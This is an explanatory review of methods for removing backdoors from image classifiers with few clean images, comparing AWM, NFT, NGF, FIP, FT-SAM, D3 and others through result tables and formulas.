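The trigger probably still had some effect in the all-to-all version of WaNet on MobileNet, even though the rate was only 13.38%. In an all-to-all attack, a network without a backdoor would give the attacker's label only by mistake. The repaired network got 19% of ordinary images wrong, so if it spread its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes, it would give the attacker's label about 2% of the time.

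An attacker might try to defeat AWM by planting several triggers, since AWM simulates only one at a time. Chai and Chen planted three in a ShuffleNet. After they applied AWM with ten images, each trigger's attack success rate was between 10.34% and 16.21%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.86% to 71.83%. They suggest that once AWM has weakened the most prominent trigger, the search moves on to the next.

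Traffic signs were much easier. With one image for each of GTSRB's 43 classes, AWM lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 5.4 points on ResNet-18 and 2.2 to 4.2 points on the small VGG across the five single-target attacks. Signs of the same class look much more alike than two photographs of dogs, so one example probably represents its class better. Accuracy fell more with the all-to-all attack, from 98.59% to 87.33% on ResNet-18.

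Chai and Chen count a repair as successful if the attack success rate falls below 1.5/c, where c is the number of classes. For GTSRB, that threshold is about 3.5%. AWM left a higher rate in six of the ten single-target tests, up to 7.05%. But the rule assumes classes of equal size, and GTSRB's are unequal. AWM left about 5% for the two Trojan attacks on ResNet-18 even with 5,000 clean images, so most of the remaining measured success probably comes from images that really belong to the target class.

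### Which parts of AWM matter?

Chai and Chen also turned ANP into AWM one step at a time. They replaced the neuron masks with weight masks that can take any value between 0 and 1, then replaced the perturbed weights with a simulated trigger, and finally added the penalty on large masks. The next table shows their ten-image results on ResNet-18, averaged over the same five attacks.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
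|---|---|---|
| ANP | 60.5% | 36.5% |
| With a mask for each weight | 66.8% | 12.4% |
| With a simulated trigger as well | 75.7% | 11.8% |
| Full AWM | 75.1% | 9.8% |

Going from 4,810 masks to millions improved both measures, the opposite of what one would expect from counting parameters. But this comparison can't separate the effect of using more masks from the effect of leaving them unrounded, because ANP also rounds its masks to 0 or 1. The simulated trigger mostly helped preserve accuracy. The penalty made little difference on average, but it lowered accuracy on four attacks and raised it by almost ten points on l₂-inv.

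Small differences in this table may not mean much. ANP's accuracy on BadNets, for example, is about seven points lower in this ablation than in the main one-shot results. Chai and Chen also report AWM without the mask penalty in two ablations. By their formulas the method is the same in both, but its accuracy on BadNets is 80.38% in one and 66.32% in the other. A possible reason is that one random set of ten images can work much better than another.

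The limit on the simulated trigger has a clearer effect. With ten images, removing it lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 63.6% and raised the average attack success rate from 9.8% to 20.6%. An unlimited pattern can change an image beyond recognition. The masks then have to adapt to images unlike the network's normal inputs, and the pattern may no longer resemble the real trigger. Chai and Chen recommend setting the limit, τ, between 50 and 1,000 for images of this size.

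### Masking neurons and blending images

NFT returns to one mask per neuron and replaces the trigger search with MixUp, a common way of varying training images. MixUp blends two images and their labels in the same proportions:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

If λ is 0.7, mixing a frog image with a ship image gives a picture that is 70% frog and 30% ship, and the network should split its confidence between the two classes in the same proportions. Training on such pictures teaches the network not to let a faint added pattern, such as a trigger, decide the whole label.

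NFT trains the masks to lower the loss on these blends and leaves the biases alone. It limits the changes in two ways.

Karim and colleagues give each mask in layer l a lower limit of μ(l) = αe^(−βl). Of the settings they tested, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5 gave the best results. With these values, the limit is about 0.29 in the second layer, 0.07 in the fifth and 0.005 in the tenth. NFT leaves the first layer unchanged. Because the limits are above zero, it never switches a neuron off completely.

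NFT also adds a penalty for moving the masks away from their starting value of 1:

penalty = (0.0005 / n_c) × Σ |1 − mᵢ|

where n_c is the number of clean images per class. With ten CIFAR-10 images the multiplier is 0.0005, and with 500 it is 0.00001. The penalty therefore keeps the network close to its original state when data are scarce and allows larger changes when there is more evidence for them. AWM's penalty pulls the other way, towards masks of zero.

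NFT, which does not search for triggers, is also faster. In Karim and colleagues' tests, it took an average of 28.4 seconds per repair, compared with 112.5 for AWM and 118.1 for ANP.

### What the MixUp theorem proves

A defender who knew the trigger δ could add it to the clean images, keep their correct labels and train the network to ignore it. Karim and colleagues call the loss on those images the "ideal" loss. Their theorem says that the MixUp loss is never smaller:

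L_mix ≥ (1/N) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ)), provided that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

N is the number of clean images and ℓ is the loss on one of them. If the inequality holds, a low MixUp loss guarantees a low loss on triggered images, even though the defender has never seen the trigger.

The size limit ε depends on the average of 1 − λ, the length of the shortest clean image (treated as a vector of pixel values), and how closely the network's gradient aligns with the images. When λ averages one half, ε is at most half the length of that image, and it is much smaller if the alignment is poor.

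The theorem covers two-class classification with a logistic loss, for networks whose output equals their gradient multiplied by the input, and it relies on a second-order approximation of the loss. The proof in Karim and colleagues' supplement also assumes that the network responds less strongly to the trigger than to the image. They justify this on the grounds that a repaired network should behave that way, but a backdoored network does the opposite, so the proof assumes much of what it needs to show.

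The guarantee would be loose even if every assumption held. The MixUp loss can't reach zero, because no output gives zero loss on a blended label. With two equally common classes and λ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss can't fall below 0.25. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so even at that minimum the trigger could still fool up to 36% of the clean images. The theorem doesn't cover new images.

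Experiments offer better evidence that MixUp helps. With 500 clean images, NFT lowered Blend's attack success rate from 100% to 0.31%. When Karim and colleagues replaced MixUp with CutMix, AugMix or Cutout, three other common ways of varying images, the rate stayed above 99%. Those three worked much better against BadNets, leaving rates of 5% to 7%. MixUp may be especially suited to Blend because both lay one picture faintly over another.

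### NFT with 10 and 100 images

Karim and colleagues tested NFT on CIFAR-10 against Input-Aware, WaNet and LIRA, an attack that learns a barely visible trigger. They poisoned 10% of the training data. Before repair, the three networks averaged 92.3% clean accuracy, and every attack success rate was above 98%. The table shows clean accuracy lost / attack success rate left, averaged over the three attacks. The attack success rates appear to exclude images from the target class, so 0% is ideal.

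| Method | 10 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 30.8 points / 87.1% | 7.1 points / 9.1% |
| NFT | 10.1 points / 4.8% | 2.8 points / 2.2% |
| NFT without the penalty | 16.3 points / 4.9% | 9.3 points / 2.2% |
| NFT without MixUp | 10.3 points / 11.5% | 3.0 points / 9.2% |
| NFT without the layer limits | 10.7 points / 5.8% | 3.9 points / 4.0% |

The penalty preserved 6.3 points of accuracy with ten images and 6.5 with 100, even though it was ten times weaker with 100. Karim and colleagues report a similar benefit of about seven points. The penalty hardly affected the attack success rate.

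MixUp lowered the attack success rate by about seven points at both budgets. Without MixUp, training the masks on ten ordinary images still cut the rate from about 99% to 11.5%. The theorem doesn't explain that result, because those images had no trigger and weren't blended.

With ten images, AWM left attack success rates of 83% to 91%. When its designers, Chai and Chen, tested it with ten images against WaNet at the same poison rate, it left rates of only 7.49% on ShuffleNet and 8.92% on MobileNet. The two teams used different networks, but each was also testing its own method.

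NFT loses much less accuracy when it has a few more images per class. In the supplement's test against Input-Aware, accuracy was 92.52% before repair. After repair, it was 83.10% with ten images (one per class), 89.90% with 50 (five per class) and 90.84% with 250. Going from one image per class to five therefore cut the loss from 9.4 points to 2.6. The main paper gives 80.51% for the same ten-image test, which would make the gain larger.

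Datasets with more classes provide more images in a one-shot repair, but the extra images didn't reduce the accuracy loss. Karim and colleagues tested a Trojan attack and ISSBA, which hides a different invisible trigger in each image. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy / attack success rate, in per cent.

| Dataset | Clean images | Trojan: before | Trojan: after NFT | ISSBA: before | ISSBA: after NFT |
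|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 96.27 / 99.50 | 86.47 / 7.31 | 97.26 / 99.42 | 84.28 / 6.53 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 59.16 / 100 | 48.47 / 11.26 | 60.65 / 98.52 | 47.11 / 13.93 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 74.02 / 99.21 | 62.84 / 14.65 | 74.38 / 98.23 | 61.03 / 17.43 |

NFT lost between 10 and 14 points in every case, and the trigger worked more often on the datasets with more classes. On GTSRB, NFT's loss was well above the one to five points AWM usually lost in Chai and Chen's tests, so neither method is clearly better with one image per class.

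### Early layers or late ones?

NFT allows larger changes in later layers because Karim and colleagues believe that backdoors affect those layers more. They tested whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in the early layers by freezing the last five convolutional layers of a clean network and training the rest on poisoned data. The attack success rate exceeded 90% only when they poisoned 75% of the data, and clean accuracy was then around 25%, which a defender would notice immediately.

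Chai and Chen found that masking early layers removed the backdoor more effectively. They applied AWM to one convolutional layer at a time in a small VGG with an all-to-all backdoor, using 100 clean images. Masking only the first layer reduced the attack success rate to 3.34%, but masking only the sixth and last layer left it at 60.19%. Masking the first layer also reduced accuracy the most, to 93.75%, compared with 97.37% for the last. They say they ran this test on CIFAR-10, but the figures match their GTSRB results.

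The two findings can both be right. A trigger has to pass through the early layers to reach the rest of the network, so shrinking a few early weights can block it wherever most of the backdoor lies. NFT's results also suggest that the choice of layers isn't critical, since removing its layer limits lowered accuracy by less than a point with ten images.

### Resetting suspicious outputs

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* tests a different method, ULRL ("unlearn and relearn"). It mostly used 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and never fewer than 50, or five per class, so its results don't directly show whether one image per class is enough.

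ULRL looks for the backdoor in the final layer, which has one neuron for each class:

1. Train the network to do worse on the clean set until its accuracy falls below 20%.
2. Flag the final-layer neurons whose weights changed unusually much.
3. Restore the original network and give the flagged neurons new random weights.
4. Fine-tune the whole network on the clean set, with a penalty that pushes the flagged neurons away from their old weights.

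ULRL's penalty in step 4 is the cosine similarity between a neuron's old and new weights. It is lowest when the two point in opposite directions, so the penalty favors weights that reverse the neuron's old response to its inputs over weights that only erase it.

In a worked example with Blend and 500 images, step 2 flagged the neurons for class 0, which was the attacker's target, and class 6. Resetting them changed 1,026 of the network's about 11 million parameters. After eight passes through the clean set, the attack success rate had fallen from 99.92% to 0.49%, and clean accuracy from 93.47% to 90.43%.

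Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, 500 images were enough to lower the average attack success rate from 98.18% to 1.23%. Average clean accuracy rose by 0.66 percentage points, mainly because three of the attacks had left their networks below 85% and fine-tuning recovered some of the lost accuracy.

With 50 or 100 images, ULRL left too much of the backdoor in place for four attacks: WaNet, Input-Aware, a low-frequency pattern and SSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image. The ULRL paper suggests that step 2 needs a minimum amount of clean data to find the right neurons. ULRL also fine-tunes every weight in step 4, without the limits that AWM and NFT place on their masks.

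### Correcting triggered images at run time

A defender can also leave the network unchanged and correct its internal signals while it classifies an image. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (*Kill it with FIRE*, 2026) found that, at least in some layers, a trigger often shifts those signals by a similar amount and direction for every image. Subtracting the shift can restore the correct label.

FIRE needs another system to flag images that may contain a trigger. It estimates the shift in a layer as

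b = ½ (average for flagged images − average for clean images) + ½ (average for flagged images − average for altered copies)

The altered copies are the flagged images after blurring and colour changes, which tend to damage a trigger more than the main content of a picture. For each flagged image, FIRE updates b and subtracts it in one layer after another, starting with the earliest. It returns the first label that differs from the original. The clean images don't need labels, because FIRE uses only their average signals. By default, it uses 100 clean images, or ten per class on CIFAR-10 and about two per class on GTSRB.

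The next table shows how often a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 classified triggered images correctly. The "known trigger" column comes from a separate test in which Ahlers and colleagues measured the shift from 100 images with and without the real trigger, and chose the best layer.

| Attack | No correction | First flagged image | Tenth flagged image | Known trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
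| BadNets | 5.27% | 22.56% | 86.22% | 91.66% | 91.84% |
| Blend | 0.18% | 25.44% | 64.00% | 92.97% | 93.57% |
| Input-Aware | 2.54% | 24.56% | 72.11% | 88.13% | 91.28% |
| WaNet | 3.90% | 17.56% | 71.44% | 89.69% | 91.19% |

The poor start follows from the formula. With only one flagged image, subtracting b replaces the image's signals with an equal mixture of the average clean image and its own altered copy. As more flagged images arrive, their individual content averages out and b approaches the shift the trigger causes. The accuracy gap between the tenth image and the known trigger is what FIRE still loses by having to estimate the shift.

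FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, while ZIP, an earlier method that cleans the image itself with a generative model, took about 1.4 seconds or more. Because FIRE never changes the weights, the network stays as accurate as before on images that the detector doesn't flag. But the backdoor is still in the network, so a triggered image that the detector misses gets the attacker's label.

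## Can fine-tuning be changed so that it keeps accuracy on little data?

AWM and NFT can only rescale what a network has already learned. Fine-tuning has no such limit, and it tends to overfit when given only a few hundred clean images. Researchers have tried to constrain fine-tuning by tuning fewer parameters and by steering the weights towards values at which the backdoor no longer works.

### Two early attempts

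Neural attention distillation (NAD), from 2021, trains the network to imitate a copy of itself fine-tuned on the clean set. But that copy may still contain the backdoor. In tests by Wei and colleagues with 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the Blend attack's success rate was 96.11% after ordinary fine-tuning and 97.69% after NAD. Over seven attacks, the average was 38.86% after fine-tuning and 37.20% after NAD.

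Super-fine-tuning changes only the learning rate. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) steadily raised the rate from low to high, lowered it again, and repeated the cycle, with lower peaks after about ten passes through the data. They found that high rates make the network forget triggers and low rates preserve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the method cut Blend's attack success rate from 99.7% to 8.2%, with a final accuracy of 93.7%.

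However, Sha and colleagues give the defender a clean version of the network's original training set. On CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 images, so their results are weak evidence of how well fine-tuning would work for a defender with 500.

### Tuning only the last layer

The last layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 uses 5,120 weights to turn 512 features into scores for ten classes. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned different parts of such networks on about 500 clean images at a learning rate of 0.01. These are averages over BadNets, Blend, a Trojan attack and Input-Aware:

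| Part tuned | Accuracy lost | Attack success left |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 6.2 points | 4.5% |
| Everything except the last layer | 6.7 points | 4.8% |
| Last layer, ordinary gradient descent | 1.7 points | 96.3% |
| Last layer, natural gradient | 3.6 points | 1.5% |

The last row is their method, Natural Gradient Fine-tuning (NGF). It replaces the ordinary update with

θ ← θ − αF⁻¹∇L, where F = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

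Here α is the learning rate, n is the number of clean images, and gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to image i's correct label. F is the Fisher information matrix. If moving the weights in some direction hardly changes the network's outputs on clean images, F is small in that direction and its inverse makes the step longer. NGF can therefore move the weights far in directions that barely affect clean accuracy.

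With 500 images, the 5,120 × 5,120 matrix F has rank at most 500, so it has no exact inverse and any implementation has to approximate one.

NGF's advantage over full fine-tuning doesn't seem to come from tuning fewer weights. When Karim and colleagues used NGF to tune every layer, it kept an average accuracy of 88.0% over seven attacks, compared with 87.6% when it tuned only the last layer and 85.3% for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. Tuning only the last layer was faster, taking 38.3 seconds, compared with 173.2 for NGF on all layers and 78.1 for ordinary full fine-tuning.

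NGF's performance declined gradually with less clean data in its developers' test against BadNets. The network's accuracy was 92.96% before repair, 88.32% after repair with 500 clean images, and 86.82% with 50. The attack success rate after repair was 1.86% with 500 images and 6.91% with 50.

### Does a frozen feature extractor protect the backdoor?

The last layer's only input is an image's 512 features. If a triggered frog and an ordinary plane produce the same features, any last layer that labels the plane correctly will also label the frog a plane. No optimiser or amount of clean data can change that, so tuning only the last layer could make repair impossible.

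Min and colleagues tried tuning either the last layer or all the layers before it. At poison rates of 10% and above, ordinary tuning of the last layer brought every attack success rate below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. But at rates of 0.5% and 1%, the average attack success rate was 89.94% before this tuning and 90.91% after it. Setting the last layer to random weights, freezing it, and tuning the other layers lowered the average to 15.11%.

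They attribute the failure to the mixing of triggered and clean features at low poison rates. But the mixing can't have been complete, because NGF also changes only the last layer, and it worked much better against two of the attacks when they ran it on the same networks. At a poison rate of 1%, it lowered the attack success rate to 6.69% for BadNets and 10.73% for Blend, compared with 100% and 98.98% after ordinary last-layer tuning. So a last layer that mostly ignored the trigger existed, but ordinary gradient descent didn't find it. NGF did much worse against the clean-label attack, where the success rate was still 59.08%.

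Ordinary last-layer tuning failed in the NGF experiments even at a 10% poison rate, probably because the learning rate was too low. Min and colleagues used rates of 0.3 to 0.7, at least 30 times higher. Training for longer helped only against some attacks. After Karim and colleagues made 2,500 passes through the data instead of 100, the attack success rate was 7.13% for Blend but still 82.34% for BadNets.

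### Tuning singular values

Karim and colleagues later developed Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP), whose fast version makes small changes to every layer's description instead of tuning one layer. It relies on the fact that any weight matrix W is a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern v, multiplies the response by a strength σ, and produces one output pattern u. The strengths are the matrix's singular values, which are never negative.

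A layer with two inputs and two outputs might have weights of 2 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. Its singular values are 3, for inputs that rise and fall together, and 1, for inputs that move in opposite directions. Lowering the second singular value from 1 to 0 changes all four weights to 1.5. The layer still responds to the sum of its inputs in the same way, but its output no longer depends on the difference between them.

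Fast FIP freezes the patterns and tunes only their strengths, the singular values. A convolutional layer with 5×5 filters, 128 input channels and 256 output channels has 819,200 weights but only 256 singular values. Changing a singular value can weaken an existing pattern, as a mask can, or strengthen it, but can't create a new one.

FIP minimises

L(θ) + η_F Tr(F) + (η_r/2) Σ F̄ᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

- L is the loss on the clean set, and η_F and η_r set the strength of the other two terms.
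- Tr(F), the sum of the diagonal entries of F, measures how sharply the loss reacts to small changes in the weights. Karim and colleagues reduce it because of the sharper minima in backdoored networks.
- θ̄ holds the original weights, and F̄ is the Fisher matrix computed once at those weights.

The last term, the Fisher penalty, protects ordinary accuracy by penalizing changes to a weight more heavily when the network's outputs on clean images depend strongly on it. In the linear example, F̄ⱼⱼ equals λⱼ/s², so the penalty is proportional to Σ λⱼΔⱼ², which is exactly the error that a change in the weights adds. Changing the trigger's weight adds no penalty, but no term in the objective pushes that weight towards zero either, so FIP also depends on the backdoor sharing weights with ordinary features.

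A weakness of the penalty is that, when the clean set is small, a few difficult images may determine which weights it protects. Because F̄ uses squared gradients, an image that the network classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence contributes about 250,000 times less to F̄ than one at 50%, other things being equal.

Karim and colleagues tested each part of FIP on CIFAR-10. Averaged over eight attacks, their results are:

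| Version | Accuracy lost | Attack success left | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast FIP | 2.3 points | 1.5% | 20.8 s |
| Tuning all weights | 2.7 points | 1.8% | 91.7 s |
| Fast FIP without the Fisher penalty | 5.0 points | 1.4% | 18.6 s |
| Fast FIP without the sharpness term | 1.9 points | 4.6% | 14.4 s |

The times for the fast versions leave out the 3.63 seconds needed to compute the singular values. The Fisher penalty saved 2.7 points of accuracy, while tuning only singular values saved about half a point. As with NGF, tuning fewer parameters mainly made the repair faster.

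The published figures for NGF and FIP may be unreliable, because they match more closely than results from two different methods should. Both papers test 13 of the same attacks on CIFAR-10, and for nine of them the attack success rates after repair are identical to two decimal places. The results against BadNets with 100, 250 and 350 clean images are identical in both accuracy and attack success. The five accuracies that FIP's paper lists for sharpness-aware fine-tuning, using 50 to 500 images, are also the same as those NGF's paper lists for AWM. Some of these numbers were probably carried over from one paper to the other by mistake.

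FIP's performance on very small clean sets remains uncertain. Karim and colleagues report that, with ten clean images, FIP reduced the BadNets attack's success rate from 100% to 7.38% and lowered accuracy from 92.96% to 83.82%. This accuracy loss would be smaller than AWM's in Chai and Chen's one-shot tests, but the result needs an independent check.

### Taking the gradient from a worse position

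Ordinary fine-tuning stalls once the gradient is close to zero. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, get a larger gradient by computing it at nearby weights where the network does worse. Their method, FT-SAM, solves

min over w of [ max over ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

where w holds all the weights, ε is a temporary change to them, ρ limits its size, and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Each update has four steps:

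1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of clean images.
2. Move the weights uphill by ε = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + ε.
4. Return to w and apply the second gradient there.

T makes the temporary changes larger for larger weights. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling after finding that the neurons most affected by a trigger tend to have large weights. FT-SAM shrank the weights of those neurons more than the weights of others, whereas ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed them.

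They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned for most attacks. The next table averages their results over eight attacks. It leaves out the two clean-label attacks, whose networks started at about 84.5% accuracy and improved with almost any fine-tuning. Each cell shows accuracy lost / attack success remaining.

| Clean images | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 points / 40.8% | 0.2 points / 2.1% |
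| 2,500 | 0.7 points / 46.5% | 0.5 points / 2.5% |
| 500 | 1.0 points / 58.5% | 2.1 points / 2.2% |

FT-SAM removed the backdoors about equally well with every amount of clean data tested, but its accuracy loss quadrupled when the data shrank from 2,500 images to 500. With 500 images, ordinary fine-tuning kept one percentage point more accuracy than FT-SAM, but the triggers still worked more than half the time.

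### Resetting suspect weights first

Fine-tuning a network after pruning it can bring the backdoor back, although the two steps together should combine the strengths of both. Zhu and colleagues used 2,500 clean images to fine-tune networks that ANP had already pruned. The attack success rate of a low-frequency trigger rose from 26.38% to 63.33%, and that of SSBA rose from 16.18% to 35.46%. With FT-SAM as the second step, the rates fell to 4.00% and 4.16%.

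Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), which Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, introduced, tries to prevent this. It also uses 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a copy of the network to do worse on the clean set until its accuracy is around chance level.
2. Add up how much each neuron's weights changed, and select the neurons that changed most.
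3. In the original network, set the most-changed weights of those neurons to zero.
4. Fine-tune the network to minimise L + λ‖∇L‖, where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large gradients.

Lin and colleagues made backdoored networks unlearn clean images and, separately, triggered ones, and found that largely the same neurons changed most in both cases. TSBD can therefore select suspect neurons without a trigger. ULRL also finds suspect neurons by unlearning, but it resets whole neurons in the final layer, while TSBD can zero single weights anywhere in the network.

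They added the penalty in step 4 because they also observed that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients than those in clean ones. Computing the penalty exactly would be slow, so they blend the ordinary gradient with one computed after a small step that increases the loss. This second gradient is the one FT-SAM uses, without the scaling by weight size. TSBD's fine-tuning therefore closely resembles FT-SAM, and Zhu and colleagues tested a similar combination, ANP followed by FT-SAM.

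### Pushing the last layer away from its old weights

Feature shift tuning (FST), from Min and colleagues, trains the whole network but forces the last layer to change direction. It starts by giving the last layer random weights, then solves

min over θ, w of [ L(θ, w) + α⟨w, w₀⟩ ], with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

Here w₀ holds the last layer's original weights, w its new ones, and θ the weights of all the other layers. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the old and new weights point the same way, so the penalty pushes them apart. Without the condition on length, training could lower the penalty indefinitely by making w longer.

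This forces the earlier layers to change their features, as a frozen random last layer does. If a trigger still produces the old features, the network no longer reliably predicts the target class.

Min and colleagues compared FST with other methods on 19 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. They poisoned between 0.3% and 5% of the training data and gave the defender 2%, or 1,000 images. Before repair, the networks averaged 94.06% accuracy and an 87.81% attack success rate.

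| Method | Accuracy lost | Attack success left |
|---|---|---|
| FST | 1.0 points | 0.5% |
| Random last layer, then tune everything | 0.6 points | 43.9% |
| Random last layer, frozen, then tune the rest | 2.6 points | 11.8% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 2.0 points | 22.1% |
| NGF | 3.0 points | 15.0% |
| ANP | 3.4 points | 7.9% |

The sharpness-aware result comes from a simplified version of the method, because Zhu and colleagues had not yet released their code. The comparison somewhat favors ANP, since Min and colleagues reported its results at thresholds that gave low attack success rates. FST is Min and colleagues' own method, but its lead in this test is large. They also reduced the clean set to 50 images, and the overall attack success rate stayed below 2%.

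FST reduced accuracy much more on Tiny-ImageNet, where Min and colleagues used a Swin Transformer, an attention-based image network pre-trained on ImageNet. With 5,000 clean images (25 per class), accuracy fell from 85.22% to 79.67%. They warn that this kind of tuning can damage features learned in pre-training. Freezing a random last layer instead reduced accuracy to 71.51%.

Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), from Wei and colleagues, makes the push away from the old weights its main goal. In its ideal form, it looks for the most distant weights that still keep the clean loss below a limit ε. In practice it solves

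min over θ of [ −d(w, w₀) + λ max(0, L(θ) − ε) ], with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

where θ now includes every weight in the network, w is the last layer's share of them, and d is the distance between the old and new last layers. Wei and colleagues set λ to 10 and ε to 0.1. The clean loss has no effect while it is below 0.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% for the correct label. They measure distance only in the last layer to limit overfitting, although all the layers can change.

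D3's distance and FST's inner product rank last layers in the same order. If w and w₀ both have length C, then

‖w − w₀‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩

so a larger distance always means a smaller inner product. The methods differ in where they start and in how they balance the push against the clean loss.

With 2,500 images and a 10% poison rate, D3 left an average attack success rate of 0.46% over seven attacks, compared with 3.91% for FT-SAM. FT-SAM kept accuracy slightly higher, at 92.46% compared with 91.93% for D3. Wei and colleagues also varied the number of images for the BadNets, Blend and WaNet attacks. As it fell from 5,000 to 2,500 and then 500, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 92.1% and then 90.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 0.3% and then 2.2%.

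Results against the BadNets and Blend attacks can be roughly compared at similar budgets. Each row comes from the developers' own tests, and the networks and poison rates differ. Each cell shows accuracy lost / attack success remaining.

| Method | Clean images | BadNets | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGF | 500 | 4.6 points / 1.9% | 2.9 points / 0.4% |
| Fast FIP | 500 | 3.6 points / 1.9% | 1.9 points / 0.4% |
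| FT-SAM | 500 | 2.9 points / 1.3% | 2.6 points / 3.0% |
| D3 | 500 | 2.8 points / 2.3% | 2.8 points / 2.9% |
| FST | 1,000 | 0.9 points / 0.0% | 2.0 points / 3.1% |

With 500 images, all four methods made the backdoors nearly useless but lowered accuracy by roughly two to five points. Differences of a point between the methods may be due to the networks used.

### Stay close or move away?

NFT penalises masks for moving away from 1, and FIP penalises changes to important weights. But Wei and colleagues argue that a repair must move the weights out of the region around their original values, because the backdoor still works there.

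Their strongest evidence comes from an attacker who anticipates fine-tuning. This attacker uses sharpness-aware training to plant the backdoor in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the backdoor loss. At the strongest setting they tried, the attack success rates after repair were:

| Method | BadNets | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 95.60% | 99.78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.24% | 82.17% |
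| Super-fine-tuning | 73.15% | 95.23% |
| NFT | 68.75% | 93.58% |
| FT-SAM | 54.79% | 91.93% |
| FST | 4.01% | 12.64% |
| D3 | 1.24% | 2.74% |

Only the methods that push the last layer away from its old weights worked well. This also weakens the case for removing backdoors by smoothing the loss, since these networks were trained to have a flat loss and still had strong backdoors. Karim and colleagues had found instead that when a simulated attacker trained with a sharpness penalty, the penalty itself weakened the backdoor. At the highest setting, the attack success rate fell to 76.04%, and FIP then reduced it to 6.95%.

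Both sides can be right if the direction of a change matters more than its length. Near the original weights, the same approximation that Wei and colleagues use for the backdoor loss also applies roughly to the clean loss. A move of length r raises each loss by about ½hr², where h is that loss's curvature in the direction of the move. Suppose a defender needs to raise the backdoor loss by 2 and can choose between two directions:

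| Direction | Backdoor curvature | Clean curvature | Length needed | Rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.005 |

The move in direction B is ten times longer than the move in direction A but raises clean loss only a hundredth as much. Going further in direction A would remove more of the backdoor, but clean loss would rise in the same proportion.

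D3 also fits this picture, despite being named for distance. It maximises distance only in the last layer, and its loss limit rules out weight changes that do much harm on the clean set. Distance alone wasn't enough in Min and colleagues' tests. They gave the last layer random weights, which put it far from its original weights, but when they then tuned the whole network without FST's penalty, the average attack success rate was still 43.9%.

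A defender can estimate the clean curvature from clean images, as FIP does, but needs the trigger to measure the backdoor curvature. Each method is therefore based on a guess about where the backdoor is. FT-SAM targets large weights, TSBD targets weights that change during unlearning, FST and D3 target the last layer's old direction, and AWM targets whatever responds to a simulated trigger. Wei and colleagues suggest that identifying backdoor-related weights would let D3 measure distance more accurately and lose less accuracy.

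The guess about whether to stay close to the original weights or move away from them matters more as the clean set shrinks, because a few images also give a poor estimate of which weight changes preserve accuracy. NFT's penalty for moving saved about six points of accuracy with ten images, one per class, whereas Wei and colleagues tested D3 with no fewer than 500 images. The evidence therefore favors staying close when there is only one image per class, and moving away when the attacker has planned for fine-tuning.

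## Does it matter where the clean data come from?

In most of these tests, the defender's clean images came from the same dataset as the network's training images. A real defender may not have images from that dataset. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the size of the clean set fixed and varied its source.

They set aside 5% of each dataset's training images and trained backdoored networks on the rest, with a 10% poison rate. The clean set was always 5% of the original training set, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. It came from one of five sources:

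- Training images are clean images that the network had already trained on. The researchers knew which images they had poisoned and could leave them out, which a real defender would have to guess.
- Held-out images are the 5% set aside.
- Brightness-shifted images have lighting changes that did not occur in training.
- Synthetic images come from generative models.
- External images, used only for CIFAR-10, are ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size.

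Wei and colleagues tested seven repair methods against seven attacks, running each experiment five times. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Input-Aware, SSBA, SIG and a low-frequency pattern. The repair methods were ordinary fine-tuning, FT-SAM, FST, NAD, SAU, ANP and Neural Polarizer, which inserts a new layer into the network.

### Familiar images keep accuracy but can leave the backdoor

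Training images preserved clean accuracy best with every repair method. But they sometimes left the backdoor in place, for example when the defender used ordinary fine-tuning against the Blend attack. Images from other sources worked better there. Where training images already removed the backdoor, using other sources could unpredictably raise or lower the attack success rate.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on unfamiliar images moves the weights further from their backdoored values. A network usually fits its own training images almost perfectly, so fine-tuning on them hardly changes the weights.

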